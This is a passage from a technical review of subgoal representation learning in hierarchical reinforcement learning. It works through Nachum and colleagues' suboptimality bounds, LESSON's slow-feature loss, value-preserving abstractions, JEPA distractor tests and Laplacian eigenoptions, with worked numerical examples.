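**Theorem 3** extends the result to any c. Now φ(s, π) proposes a subgoal for every c-step policy π, and the theorem compares the distributions of states after 1, 2, …, c steps. It takes a weighted average of the c distances, in which step k has weight γ^(k−1)w_k. The factor w_k is 1 for every step except the last, where it is 1/(1 − γ). The last state matters most because the manager's next decision starts there. With γ = 0.99 and c = 10, it carries about 91 per cent of the total weight. If the average is at most ε for every state and policy,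 then SubOpt(Ψ) ≤ Cε with

C = 2γR_max w̄/(1 − γ^c)

where w̄ is the sum of the weights. For any c, this sum works out to exactly 1/(1 − γ).

The proof compares the best manager that can pick policies directly with an imitator that sets subgoals instead. Wherever the first manager would pick π, the imitator sets the subgoal φ(s, π). The best subgoal-setting manager does at least as well as the imitator, so it is enough to bound the imitator's loss.

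The next step compares how often the two agents visit each state, with later visits discounted. The imitator may start a block of c steps in a different state because of errors in earlier blocks, or it may start in the same state and then visit different ones. Together these differences change the visit frequencies by at most 2γ(1 − γ)w̄ε/(1 − γ^c). An agent's value is the sum of rewards weighted by these frequencies, divided by 1 − γ, so multiplying this bound by R_max/(1 − γ) bounds the difference in value by Cε.

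### How small the error must be

If γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, all values lie between −100 and 100. Suboptimality therefore can't exceed 200 under any representation, so a bound above 200 is uninformative.

At c = 1, the constant is 2 × 0.99/0.01² = 19,800, so the bound falls below 200 only when ε is below about 0.010. At c = 10, the constant is 198/(1 − 0.99¹⁰), or about 2,071, and ε has to be below about 0.097 for the bound to fall below 200. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 at c = 10 would require an ε of at most about 0.005.

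The constant is smaller at c = 10 because the manager makes a tenth as many decisions. But the requirement is harder to meet, since every possible ten-step policy needs a subgoal that reproduces its effects.

Total variation is also a strict measure for robots. If the simulation and the behaviour are both deterministic, each behaviour leads to a single end state, and two end states a millimetre apart have a total variation distance of 1, the same as two at opposite ends of the maze. Since the last of the ten states has 91 per cent of the weight, the bound is informative only if some subgoal reproduces the end state exactly.

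### A worker reward that fits the theorem

An agent can't check Theorem 3 directly, because it would need to know the effects of every policy. Claim 2, for c = 1, and Claim 4, for any c, replace the condition with one that a neural network can be trained towards. They use a simple predictive model K:

K(s′ | s, π) ∝ ρ(s′) × exp(−D(f(s′), φ(s, π)))

Here ρ is a reference distribution over states, and ∝ means "proportional to". The model starts from ρ and raises the probability of states whose image under f lies close to φ(s, π). The network for φ therefore predicts where in the subgoal space a behaviour will lead.

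Claim 4 has two conditions. The first concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly K predicts outcomes that really come from π and is zero only for a perfect model. Its average, weighted as in Theorem 3, must be at most ε²/8 for every state and policy. The second is that the worker maximises, with the same weights,

−D(f(s′), g) + log ρ(s′) − log P_π(s′ | s)

where P_π is the true probability of the outcome under the worker's policy. SubOpt is then at most Cε, with the same C as before.

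To see why, suppose the manager sets the subgoal φ(s, π) to get the effect of π. Maximising this reward is the same as choosing the policy whose outcomes have the smallest KL divergence from K. The worker could choose π, whose divergence is at most ε²/8, so the policy it does choose has a divergence no larger than that. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of KL divergence, so both policies are within ε/2 of K in total variation. They are therefore within ε of each other, as Theorem 3 requires. The standard form of Pinsker's inequality would allow a divergence of ε²/2, so the ε²/8 bound is stricter than necessary.

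Even so, the condition is very demanding. The bound is informative only if the divergence is below about 0.0012 at c = 10, or about 0.000013 at c = 1. In a deterministic world with a finite number of states, a divergence of 0.0012 means that K gives about 99.9 per cent probability to the state that follows. A map with two outputs can hardly achieve this for an ant, because many different postures produce the same outputs. If states are continuous and outcomes are deterministic, the divergence from a smooth K is infinite.

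### What the extra terms pay for

The ordinary worker reward contains only −D(f(s′), g). The term log ρ(s′) favours states that are common under ρ, and −log P_π(s′ | s) favours behaviour whose outcomes are less predictable. Together they reward the worker for matching the whole spread of K, whereas the ordinary reward is highest when the worker gets as close to g as possible.

In theory, this could break ties between states with the same image. Suppose f keeps only x and y, and overturned ants are a hundred times rarer under ρ than upright ones at the same location. All else equal, arriving upside down would then reduce the worker's reward by log 100, or about 4.6.

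The tie returns in practice. The agent doesn't know the two probabilities, so Nachum and colleagues estimate them with K, and log ρ(s′) cancels out:

−D(f(s′), g) + D(f(s′), φ(s, π)) + log E_ρ[exp(−D(f(s̃), φ(s, π)))]

In the last term, s̃ is a state drawn from ρ. The reward now depends on the end state s′ only through f(s′). Lying upside down can still change the reward if the actions that led there change φ(s, π), but the reward no longer depends on how rare the posture is.

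The weights w_k also give the worker less reason to hurry and more reason to finish precisely, though the distance term still ignores its posture. With γ = 0.99, the last of the c steps counts 100 times as much as any other before discounting. In the earlier example, an ant that threw itself at a target 4 metres away earned −8, while one that walked there earned −18. With only the distance term and these weights, an ant that lunged and came to rest 0.1 metres off target would lose about 10 on the last step alone, which cancels its advantage over the ant that walked.

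### A contrastive training loss

The loss for f and φ comes from the KL condition. The divergence is the expected value of log P_π(s′ | s) − log K(s′ | s, π). The first part does not depend on the networks, so training can ignore it. Writing out log K and dropping log ρ(s′) for the same reason leaves

loss = D(f(s′), φ(s, π)) + log E_ρ[exp(−D(f(s̃), φ(s, π)))]

The first term pulls the image of the state that followed towards the predicted point, and the second pushes the images of other states away from it, which makes the loss contrastive. The agent uses its replay buffer as ρ and estimates the second term from a random batch of stored states.

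Without the second term, f could send every state to the same point and predict it perfectly. With both terms, that solution has a loss of 0. If f predicts the next state perfectly but places half of the stored states at the predicted point and half 5 units away, the loss is log(0.5 + 0.5e⁻⁵), or about −0.69. If only one stored state in 100 lies at the predicted point and the others are very far away, the loss falls to about −4.6. Training therefore favours features that distinguish what happened next from most of what the agent has seen.

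The loss is closely related to mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If ρ is the overall distribution of future states in the data, the average KL divergence equals the mutual information between the future state and the pair (s, π), plus the average loss. A divergence can't be negative, so the negative of the average loss is a lower bound on the mutual information, and lowering the loss raises that bound. The remaining gap is the average of the divergence that Claim 4 limits for every state and policy. To meet Claim 4's condition, f and φ would have to capture nearly everything that the current state and the chosen behaviour reveal about the future state, including the joint angles.

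Contrastive predictive coding (CPC), a method for learning representations from sequences, has a similar loss. It relates future states to the current state without considering actions, and it scores a pair of codes with a product, whereas Nachum and colleagues use the same distance function as in the worker's reward. When they tried variants closer to CPC, a product score did worse, but several distance-based variants performed about as well as their own loss. This suggests that contrastive prediction with a distance that matches the worker's reward matters more than the exact form of the loss derived from the theorem.

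### Where training departs from the theorem

Claim 4 limits the error for every state and policy, whereas the training loss is an average over the replay buffer. If one behaviour in 1,000 has an error of 1 and the others have none, the average is only 0.001. The buffer also contains only behaviour the agent has tried.

The agent represents a policy by the next c actions it took. Formally, this limits the set of behaviours to fixed action sequences that do not respond to what happens along the way. Claim 4 still holds for this set, but V* becomes the value of the best manager that commits to c actions at a time. In a deterministic world this restriction does not lower V*, because the agent could work out the right sequence in advance. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, call problems "plannable" when reacting to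 the state gives no advantage over a fixed plan. They prove that a state abstraction built from predicted outcomes allows optimal transfer between such problems.

When outcomes are random, an agent that can't react to them may do much worse, but SubOpt doesn't count this loss if V* has the same limitation. In *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Jing (2026) analyse a related loss, which arises when an agent must finish a subtask even after a better one becomes available. In their grid-world example, each step gives a reward of −1. An agent that learns and acts under this commitment has an expected return of −12. Letting the same agent reconsider at every step raises the return to −11, and also training the upper level with this freedom raises it to −8. The lower-level policies are the same in all three cases, so the loss of 4 comes entirely from commitment.

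Nachum and colleagues' worker observes each new state, so it can react in ways that the recorded action sequences do not represent. Its reward also uses K to estimate the unknown probabilities, and the estimate is accurate only once f and φ nearly satisfy Claim 4. The theorem assumes that the worker maximises its reward exactly, but in the experiments the worker, the manager and f all learn at the same time.

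### Six subgoal spaces compared

The experiments compared the learned space with five alternatives:

- the ant's true x and y, chosen by hand
- the code of a variational autoencoder
- Embed to Control (E2C), which learns a code in which actions have locally linear effects
- a space learned end to end from task reward
- the whole observation

The tasks were the maze, push, fall and block tasks, a maze with a simple point robot in place of the ant, and Ant Block Maze, in which the ant pushes a small block through the ⊃-shaped corridor. Some tasks also had the harder version with a coarse top-down image. Each agent trained for 10 million steps. Nachum and colleagues plot the median, 30th percentile and 70th percentile of ten runs, so the curves do not show how badly the worst runs did.

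Outside the point maze, only the space learned by their method approached the performance of the true x and y. Most of the alternatives made no progress. Changing the autoencoder's penalty strength did not help. The researchers attribute this to the autoencoder's need to reconstruct details that hardly matter to the task.

In another comparison, HIRO's original subgoals did about as well as subgoals given as x and y coordinates when the observation included those coordinates, but much worse when the observation was an image. The learned map is therefore most useful when coordinates are unavailable. LESSON's slow features later led to better exploration.

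To see what f had learned, the researchers plotted its two outputs along the ant's route through the maze. The plot closely resembled the true path, even when the observation contained an image instead of x and y. The data came from a trained policy, which might have made the path easier to find, but data from a random manager gave a similar result. A representation learned in Ant Maze also worked without further training in a reflected maze and in Ant Push.

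The designers helped the method by setting the number of outputs to two, the number of coordinates needed for a position on a map. They also had φ predict a displacement from f(s), so the network only needed to learn how a behaviour changes the current position in the subgoal space.

### The block and the ant

In the block tasks, the x and y coordinates of either the ant or the block would make a reasonable subgoal space. The researchers tested which one f had learned in Ant Block Maze. They took observations from four moments in an episode of a successful policy, altered only the ant's coordinates or only the block's, and measured how the output of f changed.

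Early in the episode, both changes had a noticeable effect. Overall, f was much more sensitive to the block. The researchers consider this sensible because the task reward depends mainly on the block's position.

The loss for f does not contain the task reward, however. Reward can affect f only by changing what the agent does and therefore what the replay buffer contains. One possible explanation is that the block moves little in ten steps but ends up in many different places over the whole buffer. Its position would then be easy to predict and useful for distinguishing the true next state from a random one. The experiment did not test this explanation and examined only one policy.

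With this map, the worker's reward depended mostly on where the block went, and the representation nearly excluded the ant's own position.

### Behaviour that the task reward ignores

A bound on SubOpt limits only the loss of task reward, so it does not constrain behaviour that leaves the task reward unchanged. In Ant Maze, an ant earns the same return whether it walks the last few metres or slides on its back at the same speed, so both behaviours are compatible with a SubOpt of zero. The theorem also requires the reward to depend only on the state, so it does not cover a penalty for energy use or violent movements.

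The condition in Theorem 3 is stronger than this suggests, because it does not depend on the task. Every behaviour's effect on the complete state must have a corresponding subgoal. If ε were small, the same space would work for any reward on states with the same R_max, including one that penalises overturned ants. The manager could then make the ant arrive upright, but a manager trained only to reduce the distance to the target would get no extra reward for doing so.

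The two-number maps in the experiments are far from meeting that condition. They can still have a low SubOpt on a particular task. The ant's x and y probably do in Ant Maze, although they give the manager no way to control the ant's posture. A low SubOpt on one task is therefore no evidence that the space preserves what another task would need.

### Bounds for skills that end at a boundary

In *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions*, Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues (2020) describe Theorem 3 as the strongest result at the time for using approximate knowledge to build hierarchies that preserve value. Their own bounds apply to problems with a finite number of states. The map f sorts states into groups, such as the rooms of a building. The agent acts through options, which are skills with their own starting and stopping conditions. Each option can start anywhere in one group and stops as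 soon as the agent leaves it.

Abel (2020) gives the full proofs in his doctoral thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. Three of the four conditions require each group to have at least one option that resembles the optimal option, which acts optimally until it leaves the group. In the table, N is the number of states.

| What the option must match | Limit on the value loss |
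|---|---|
| The optimal option's value, within ε_Q | ε_Q/(1 − γ) |
| Its expected reward and discounted end states, within ε_R and ε_T | (ε_R + Nε_T R_max)/(1 − γ)² |
| Its probability of ending in each state after each number of steps, within τ | τγN/(1 − γ)², only for tasks that reward reaching a goal |

The fourth condition requires the grouped problem to have nearly the same rewards and transitions as the original.

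With γ = 0.99, an ε_Q of 0.1 limits the loss to 10. Abel based the third condition on the theorem of Nachum and colleagues, but the bound for that condition is much looser. With 1,000 states, it limits the loss to 9.9 million times τ. The value in these goal tasks never exceeds 1, so the bound is informative only if τ is below about 0.0000001. The bound includes the number of states because τ limits the error for each state separately, whereas total variation already combines the errors over all states.

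Abel also proves that good options in every group are necessary, as well as sufficient, for a small value loss. If the value loss is at most η, then in every state the agent must have some option that loses at most η compared with the optimal option, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards.

These conditions require less of the subgoal space than Theorem 3 does, since one good option per group is enough. But a designer has to know something about optimal behaviour to check them. Theorem 3 requires a subgoal for every behaviour and does not refer to the optimal one, so an agent can begin training f before it has solved the task. *Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) also aims to preserve value, using learned continuous abstractions and a set of skills the agent already has.

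### Promises that the worker can keep

*Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) gives the manager a small model of the problem, in which each state stands for a region of the original state space. The model predicts how likely the agent is to move from one region to another, how soon, and how much reward it will collect on the way. An abstraction is realizable if, for each of these predictions, the worker has an option that does nearly as well or better. After both quantities are multiplied by 1 − γ, the option's reward may fall short of the prediction by at most α, and its discounted probability of reaching each neighbouring region by at most β.

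The option has to meet this requirement from every state in which the agent might enter the region. In one example with γ = 0.95, a region has two possible entry points, 11 and 21 steps from the exit. The discounted probability of reaching the exit is 0.95¹¹, or about 0.57, from the first and about 0.34 from the second. A prediction of 0.6 is therefore nearly right for the first entry point but badly wrong for the second. Cipollone and colleagues reduce this problem by conditioning the model on the region the agent came from, but that doesn't help if the agent can reach both entry points from the same region.

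If the model also never underestimates what the worker can do, the best plan in the model loses at most

(α(1 − γ̄) + βM)/((1 − γ)²(1 − γ̄))

in the real problem, where M is the number of regions and γ̄ is the model's own discount factor. The number of real states does not appear, so the bound also works for continuous robots. With γ = 0.99, γ̄ = 0.9, ten regions and α = 0, the loss is at most a million times β. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so values cannot exceed 100 and β has to be below 0.0001. Undoing the multiplication by 1 − γ, this allows an error of about 0.01 in the discounted probability of reaching a region.

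The worker maximises the task reward it collects inside the region, rather than the distance-based reward, subject to minimum discounted probabilities of reaching the neighbouring regions. If the task reward penalises falling over, the worker has a direct reason to stay upright on the way. As with SubOpt, nothing protects a coordinate that the task reward ignores.

Cipollone and colleagues also present RARL, an algorithm that learns these options from experience, and prove that with high probability it finds a near-optimal policy using a number of samples that grows only polynomially. RARL can correct a model that overestimates the reward, but it cannot change the division into regions, which someone has to supply. By contrast, Nachum and colleagues' agent learns its own map but has no way to confirm that the map satisfies the theorem.

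## Slowly changing features as the subgoal space: LESSON

LESSON, the method of Li and colleagues, trains the representation map f with a simpler loss than the one Nachum and colleagues derived from their bound. LESSON's loss depends only on how far the output of f moves in one time step and in c time steps, and involves no actions or predictions.

A manager that acts every c steps cannot control what happens between its decisions. A walking ant's leg angles swing back and forth in that time, so a worker can match a target leg angle almost at once without moving the ant anywhere. The ant's position changes little in a single step, but these changes add up over the many steps the worker needs to reach a subgoal a few metres away.

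The preference for slow features comes from slow feature analysis, which Laurenz Wiskott and Terrence Sejnowski introduced in 2002. It searches a fast-changing input, such as video, for features that vary as slowly as possible. *Interpretable Brain-Inspired Representations Improve RL Performance on Visual Navigation Tasks* (2024) gives the usual reason for this preference, that quickly varying features are often closer to noise. Under certain conditions, the objective of slow feature analysis is equivalent to that of the smoothest eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian.

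### Change over one step and over c steps

LESSON draws states from the replay buffer and minimises the average of

‖f(s_t) − f(s_{t+1})‖² + max(0, m − ‖f(s_t) − f(s_{t+c})‖²)

The first term penalises any change from one step to the next. On its own, it would be lowest if f sent every state to the same point. The second term prevents this by adding a penalty whenever two states c steps apart have images whose squared distance is less than the margin, m. Once the squared distance reaches m, moving the images further apart doesn't lower this term. Slow feature analysis instead rules out a constant f by requiring each output to have a fixed variance and different outputs to be uncorrelated.

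The table works out the loss for five possible features, with m = 1 and c = 10.

| Feature | One-step term | c-step term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torso position, advancing 0.1 per step | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Leg angle, moving 0.5 per step and back at its start after ten steps | 0.25 | 1 | 1.25 |
| A constant | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A switch that flips once in 500 steps | 0.002 | 0.98 | about 0.98 |
| An irrelevant signal, drifting 0.1 per step | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

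After ten steps the torso has moved 1 unit, which satisfies the margin. The leg is back where it started, so it incurs the full margin penalty plus a penalty for its rapid movement. Ignoring the leg would give a loss of 1, so training pushes f to leave it out.

This result depends on how long the leg takes to swing. If a full swing took 20 steps, the leg would be at the opposite point of its cycle after ten. A map that used the leg's angle and velocity to represent the cycle as a circle of diameter 1 would then have a loss of only about 0.024. Whether LESSON excludes a fast periodic variable therefore depends partly on the choice of c.

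The switch represents a rare but important change, such as a block falling into a chasm or an ant flipping onto its back. Encoding it lowers the loss by less than 0.02 compared with outputting a constant, because the switch stays the same in nearly every ten-step stretch. If f has only two outputs and encoding position takes both, there is little reason for f to retain the switch.

The margin does encourage f to use both outputs. Suppose the ant walks along x half the time and along y the other half. A map that keeps only x has an average loss of 0.505, because x does not change while the ant walks along y. A map that keeps both coordinates has a loss of 0.01.

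### Slow signals that do not matter

The irrelevant signal in the last row has exactly the same loss as the torso's position. The loss includes neither the task reward nor the agent's actions, so it does not distinguish a feature the worker can control from one that merely drifts.

The signal can drift at a different rate from the torso, because f can rescale it, as long as its small changes keep adding up in the same direction. For example, a signal that drifts by 0.001 per step also has a loss of 0.01 if f multiplies it by 100.

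An irrelevant signal can also have a lower loss than position. If the ant stands still during a tenth of the ten-step stretches, position has an average loss of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.109, while a signal that always drifts has a loss of 0.01. HIRO's ant observes one such signal, the current time step. If f kept only the time step, every action would earn the worker the same reward, so the manager could not influence the worker.

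This evidently did not happen in LESSON's experiments, where the learned space in Ant Push closely resembled the ant's x and y coordinates. But Li and colleagues do not say whether f received the time step, and they did not test the loss with added slow distractors.

### Why slow subgoals might help exploration

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem about exploration. It does not analyse the loss. Instead, it supposes that a designer must pick k features of the state as the subgoal space, and identifies the best choice under these assumptions:

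- The environment is deterministic.
- The features are independent of one another.
- Over c steps, feature i can change by at most r_i in either direction, and slower features have smaller limits.
- There is no external reward. The manager picks subgoals at random, each within a distance r_g of the current value in every chosen feature.
- The worker is optimal, so it always gets as close to the subgoal as possible.

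The theorem measures exploration by the KL divergence between a very wide Gaussian distribution over states and the distribution of states the agent visits. A smaller divergence means the agent has explored more of the state space.

**Theorem.** Under these assumptions, choosing the k slowest features gives the smallest divergence.

The proof treats exploration as a random walk in which each manager decision is one step. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of the agent's state is approximately Gaussian after many steps. Two subgoal spaces can then be compared by the variance of each feature, and more variance brings the distribution closer to the wide target.

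The proof assumes that a feature left out of the subgoal changes by a uniformly random amount between −r_i and r_i, which gives it a variance of r_i²/3. Putting the feature into the subgoal changes its variance to

r_i² − 2r_i³/(3r_g) if r_i ≤ r_g, or r_g²/3 if r_i > r_g

Suppose r_g = 2. For a slow feature with a limit of 1, the variance rises from 0.33 to 0.67 because half of the random subgoals are out of reach and the worker goes as far as it can towards them. For a fast feature with a limit of 4, the variance falls from 5.33 to 1.33 because no subgoal is more than 2 units away. The proof shows that replacing a chosen feature with a slower one never increases the divergence.

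Several of these assumptions fail for a real robot. Its sensors are noisy and its feet slip. Its features depend on each other, since an ant changes position only by moving its legs. Walls and falls limit where it can go next, whereas the random walk assumes every step has the same distribution. The worker is also far from optimal early in training, when exploration matters most.

Two other problems are more relevant to the choice of subgoal space. First, excluded features vary as widely as they can in the proof, but a trained worker leaves them wherever movement is easiest, as with the ant that always turned a leg towards its goal. If an excluded fast feature hardly varies in practice, adding it to the subgoal could increase its variance rather than reduce it.

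The other is the assumption that slower features have smaller limits over c steps. In the worked example, the torso moves less than the leg in one step but ends up further from its starting point after ten. LESSON's margin term favours such features, which change little at each step but a lot over c steps. The theorem therefore supports the general idea of slow subgoals, but it does not describe the features that the loss selects. It also treats coverage of every feature as equally valuable, whether or not the feature matters to the task.

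### The 64-link chain

The experiment closest to the theorem's setting uses a chain of 64 states. The agent starts at one end and can move forward or back, but each action has a 10 per cent chance of doing the opposite. The agent sees its state as a binary number. The lowest bit changes with every move, while the highest changes only halfway along the chain. There is no external reward, and the subgoal space has one dimension.

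LESSON explored the chain most efficiently on average over 20 runs. Using the lowest bit as the subgoal worked worst, and a randomly chosen bit did better. LESSON also explored more efficiently than an agent using the learned space of Nachum and colleagues.

The reached sets help explain these results. If the states are numbered 0 to 63, the lowest bit is 1 in every second state, so the worker is never more than one move from a state that satisfies the subgoal of setting that bit to 1. The highest bit is 1 only in the far half of the chain, so a worker at the start has to make at least 32 forward moves to reach a state where it is 1.

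However, an agent that has visited only the first few states has never seen the highest bit change, so that bit is a constant in the loss. LESSON therefore has to keep updating f as the agent reaches new states. In the image version of Ant Push, Li and colleagues found that the representation improved gradually as the agent explored, and that the agent performed worse when they stopped training f after 0.2, 0.35, 0.5 or 1 million steps. This continued updating causes the drift that HESS and *Probabilistic Subgoal Representations for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* later tried to reduce.

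### Results on the ant tasks

The main experiments used a maze with a point robot, three ant tasks (Ant Maze, Ant Push and Ant Fall), and versions of Ant Maze and Ant Push with coarse top-down images in place of coordinates. The subgoal space had two dimensions. The manager acted every 10 steps for the point robot and every 20 for the ant, except in Ant Push, where it acted every 50.

Averaged over ten runs, LESSON reached a 100 per cent success rate on Ant Maze after 1.5 million steps, more than twice as fast as the method of Nachum and colleagues. It also learned successful policies from images. EMI, a single-level exploration method that predicts dynamics in a latent space, matched LESSON in the point maze, but its performance dropped sharply with the ant.

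The comparisons do not isolate the effect of slowness. Li and colleagues built LESSON on soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, and ran the competing method from its published code, so other differences between the two agents may explain part of the performance gap. A third hierarchical method, deep covering options, hardly learned, but they ran it without its usual pretraining.

The paper also reports that, in the five ant tasks, LESSON's representation changed by an average of 0.14 to 0.18 in a single step, while the competing representation changed by 0.37 to 0.50. This is only weak evidence that LESSON's features are slower, because halving every output of a map would also halve its change, and the paper does not mention putting the outputs on a common scale.

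The theorem concerns exploration without external reward, but these tasks had dense rewards, which were deceptive because they favoured the blocked direct route to the target. During training, the target also appeared at random locations, many easier to reach than the one used for testing. The experiments therefore show that slow subgoals can help an agent escape a misleading reward, but not that they help it find a rare one. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and leave extremely sparse rewards for future work.

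In the transfer tests, they copied f and the worker from one task to another, gave the agent an untrained manager, and continued training. They tried three transfers:

- Ant Push to Ant Fall
- Ant Maze to Ant FourRooms, a maze four times as large
- Ant Push to Ant FourRooms

In all three tests, the agent learned faster and reached better final performance than one that started from scratch. Because f and the worker were transferred together, the tests do not show how much each contributed. The ant's position was also useful in every task, so the tests provide little evidence about tasks that depend on a variable that f excludes.

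Slow features also depend on the behaviour that produced the data. In *Slow Feature Analysis on Markov Chains from Goal-Directed Behavior*, Schüler, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) point out that most earlier work assumed data from a random walk. An agent pursuing a goal spends much more time in some states than in others. They find that this uneven coverage can harm value estimates based on slow features, and they examine three possible corrections.

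### Tests with slow backgrounds

The closest tests of slow distractors come from joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn a latent state by predicting the next latent state instead of the next image. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained such models on short videos of a moving dot with a noisy background. The models ignored the noise and encoded the dot's position when the noise changed in every frame, but failed to encode the dot when the noise stayed fixed throughout a video. A model that encodes only the fixed background can predict its next latent state perfectly by copying the current one.

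*Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning* (2025) found a similar failure in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. A model trained to match nearby states from the same game and separate states from different games mostly encoded the layout of the walls. The walls never move during a game but differ between games, so their layout is enough to tell games apart.

LESSON should be less vulnerable to this, because its margin applies to two states from the same episode. A feature that encodes only a background fixed for the whole episode therefore has the same loss as a constant feature. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (Gulati and Nemenman, 2026) tested a similar change in a contrastive predictive loss, comparing each frame with other frames from the same video instead of frames from other videos. When the noise was fixed, the representations recovered the position of a moving dot, or the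 angle of a filmed pendulum, about as accurately as a network trained directly to predict it.

The problem returned when the noise changed slowly within a video. With videos of 17 frames, the error was largest when the noise took about 17 frames to change substantially. Longer videos reduced this peak but never removed it. Gulati and Nemenman did not test LESSON, whose loss has a different form, but their results agree with the calculation above. LESSON should discard unchanging wallpaper, but it could encode a shadow that moves slowly across the floor.

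One early proposal was to require features to be predictable as well as slow. According to *Global Navigation Using Predictable and Slow Feature Analysis in Multiroom Environments* (2018), this combination should discard slow distractors. It could help with signals that drift at random, but it would not discard a clock, which is both slow and perfectly predictable.

### Slow subgoals without a slowness loss

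*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) trains up to four levels of world models on recorded behaviour. Each level has its own latent space and predicts in steps twice as long as those of the level below. Fast details are hard to predict that far ahead, so the upper levels tend to lose them, even though the system has no explicit slowness term.

H-JEPA specifies subgoals in these upper spaces. Like HWM, it searches for actions instead of training a worker policy, but it measures the distance between the predicted outcome and the subgoal in the upper level's space.

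In an ant maze with image observations, the ant's position was easy to recover from every level, while its body posture became harder to recover at higher levels. A single-level planner succeeded in 18 per cent of trials, compared with 39 per cent for two levels, 73 per cent for three and 63 per cent for four. A three-level planner that used one latent space throughout succeeded slightly more than half as often as three-level H-JEPA. This suggests that a slower subgoal space gave a benefit beyond that of dividing the task into shorter parts.

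Measuring distance to the goal in the upper levels' spaces gave no clear advantage in two manipulation tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube. In these tasks, the fastest variables changed less than twice as fast as the slowest, and the upper levels discarded little. The goal in the ant maze was a location, so that experiment did not measure how much losing the ant's posture would hurt performance in a task that required a particular pose.

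Slow backgrounds became a serious problem when Zhang and colleagues moved to DROID, a collection of videos of real robot arms in many scenes. The model encoded the scene and failed to track the arm. They solved this by adding an inverse-dynamics loss, which trains the model to infer the robot's action from two consecutive latent states. Neither a fixed background nor a clock reveals which action the robot took, so encoding them does not reduce this loss.

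Each plan's score compares it with an expert's recorded movements, where 0 is no better than keeping the arm still and 100 matches the expert. With the inverse-dynamics loss, a single-level model scored about 31. Without it, the score eventually fell to −81. Reversing the slowness objective, so that training rewarded change from one step to the next, avoided the worst of the collapse, but the best final score was only about 2. Penalising slowness is therefore a poor substitute for identifying what the robot controls. All these scores come from recorded data, not from running the plans on a robot.

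Other recent work supports the same distinction. *MotionJEPA* (2026) replaced the plain backgrounds of four simulated tasks with a wood texture, which substantially reduced the planning success of the single-level model that H-JEPA extends. *CF-JEPA* (2026) divides the latent state into a part the agent can control and a part it cannot. In its tests with moving distractors, the same single-level model failed with even the fewest distractors, while the divided model never collapsed. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes applying the slowness objective to features that already take actions into account, so that the result is both slow and controllable.

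But selecting only what the agent controls can exclude too much. When Sobal and colleagues trained a model by inverse dynamics on videos with three dots, it captured the dot that the actions moved but missed other useful information. A subgoal representation f learned this way might leave out a block until the ant begins to push it.

Tasks that depend on fast variables need a different remedy. *Periodic Skill Discovery* (2025) maps states to a circle, so that one cycle of a gait becomes one trip around it, and learns skills with controllable periods. The paper also combines this method with *METRA* (2023), which learns a latent space based on the number of steps between states. The combined agent can vary both its direction and its rhythm. Neither method has a manager that sets subgoals, but a manager using the circular space could specify how fast the legs should cycle.

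## Laplacian and successor-representation spaces: eigenoptions

Like LESSON, methods based on the graph Laplacian favour features that change smoothly, but many of them reward the worker differently. The manager picks one feature and a direction, up or down, and the worker earns reward for changing the feature in that direction. *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (Machado, Bellemare and Bowling, 2017) introduced skills trained with this reward and called them eigenoptions.

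### A corridor of four states

To build the Laplacian, treat each state as a point in a graph and link two states if the agent can step from one to the other. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 for every linked pair and a 0 elsewhere. The degree matrix D lists each state's number of links on its diagonal. The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. For a corridor of four states, each linked to the next, it is

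```
 1  -1   0   0
-1   2  -1   0
 0  -1   2  -1
 0   0  -1   1
```

A vector u assigns a number u(s) to each state s. The product uᵀLu expands to the sum of (u(s) − u(s′))² over all links, so it is small when neighbouring states have similar numbers. An eigenvector e is a vector that L only rescales, so Le = λe, where λ is its eigenvalue. If e has length 1, λ equals this sum of squared differences for u = e, so an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue is smooth, meaning that its values change little between neighbouring states.

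| Eigenvalue | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.586 | 0.653 | 0.271 | −0.271 | −0.653 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3.414 | 0.271 | −0.653 | 0.653 | −0.271 |

The first eigenvector has the same value in every state, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The second falls steadily from one end of the corridor to the other, so it works as a position coordinate, although the calculation used only the links between states. The third separates the ends from the middle, and the fourth changes sign at every step.

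The Laplacian representation keeps the d smoothest eigenvectors, so f(s) = (e₁(s), …, e_d(s)). Earlier work called these eigenvectors proto-value functions and used them to estimate values. The map f doesn't depend on the task reward.

### Reward for moving along a direction

For a chosen eigenvector e, a move from s to s′ earns the worker

worker reward = e(s′) − e(s)

With the second eigenvector, walking from state 4 to state 1 gives rewards of 0.383, 0.541 and 0.383. Walking back gives the same rewards with a negative sign. Because the sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, Machado and colleagues train one skill with e and another with −e. Here, −e rewards walking towards state 4. The corridor has three non-constant eigenvectors, so it gives six skills.

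The subgoal in this scheme is an axis of the subgoal space and a sign, rather than a point, so a step from state 3 to state 2 gives a reward of 0.541 whether or not the worker continues to state 1. FeUdal Networks also use directions, but their cosine reward does not depend on how far the latent state moves, whereas an eigenoption's reward increases with the size of the change.

States with the same entry in e earn the same reward. If the corridor is two states wide, the second eigenvector has equal values in both rows, so stepping from one row to the other earns nothing. The row is then an excluded coordinate for this skill, even though another eigenvector in the same space represents it.

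Without discounting, the rewards add up to the last entry minus the first, whichever route the worker took. With a discount factor γ below 1, the return from state s works out to

(1 − γ) × [e(s₁) + γe(s₂) + γ²e(s₃) + …] − e(s)

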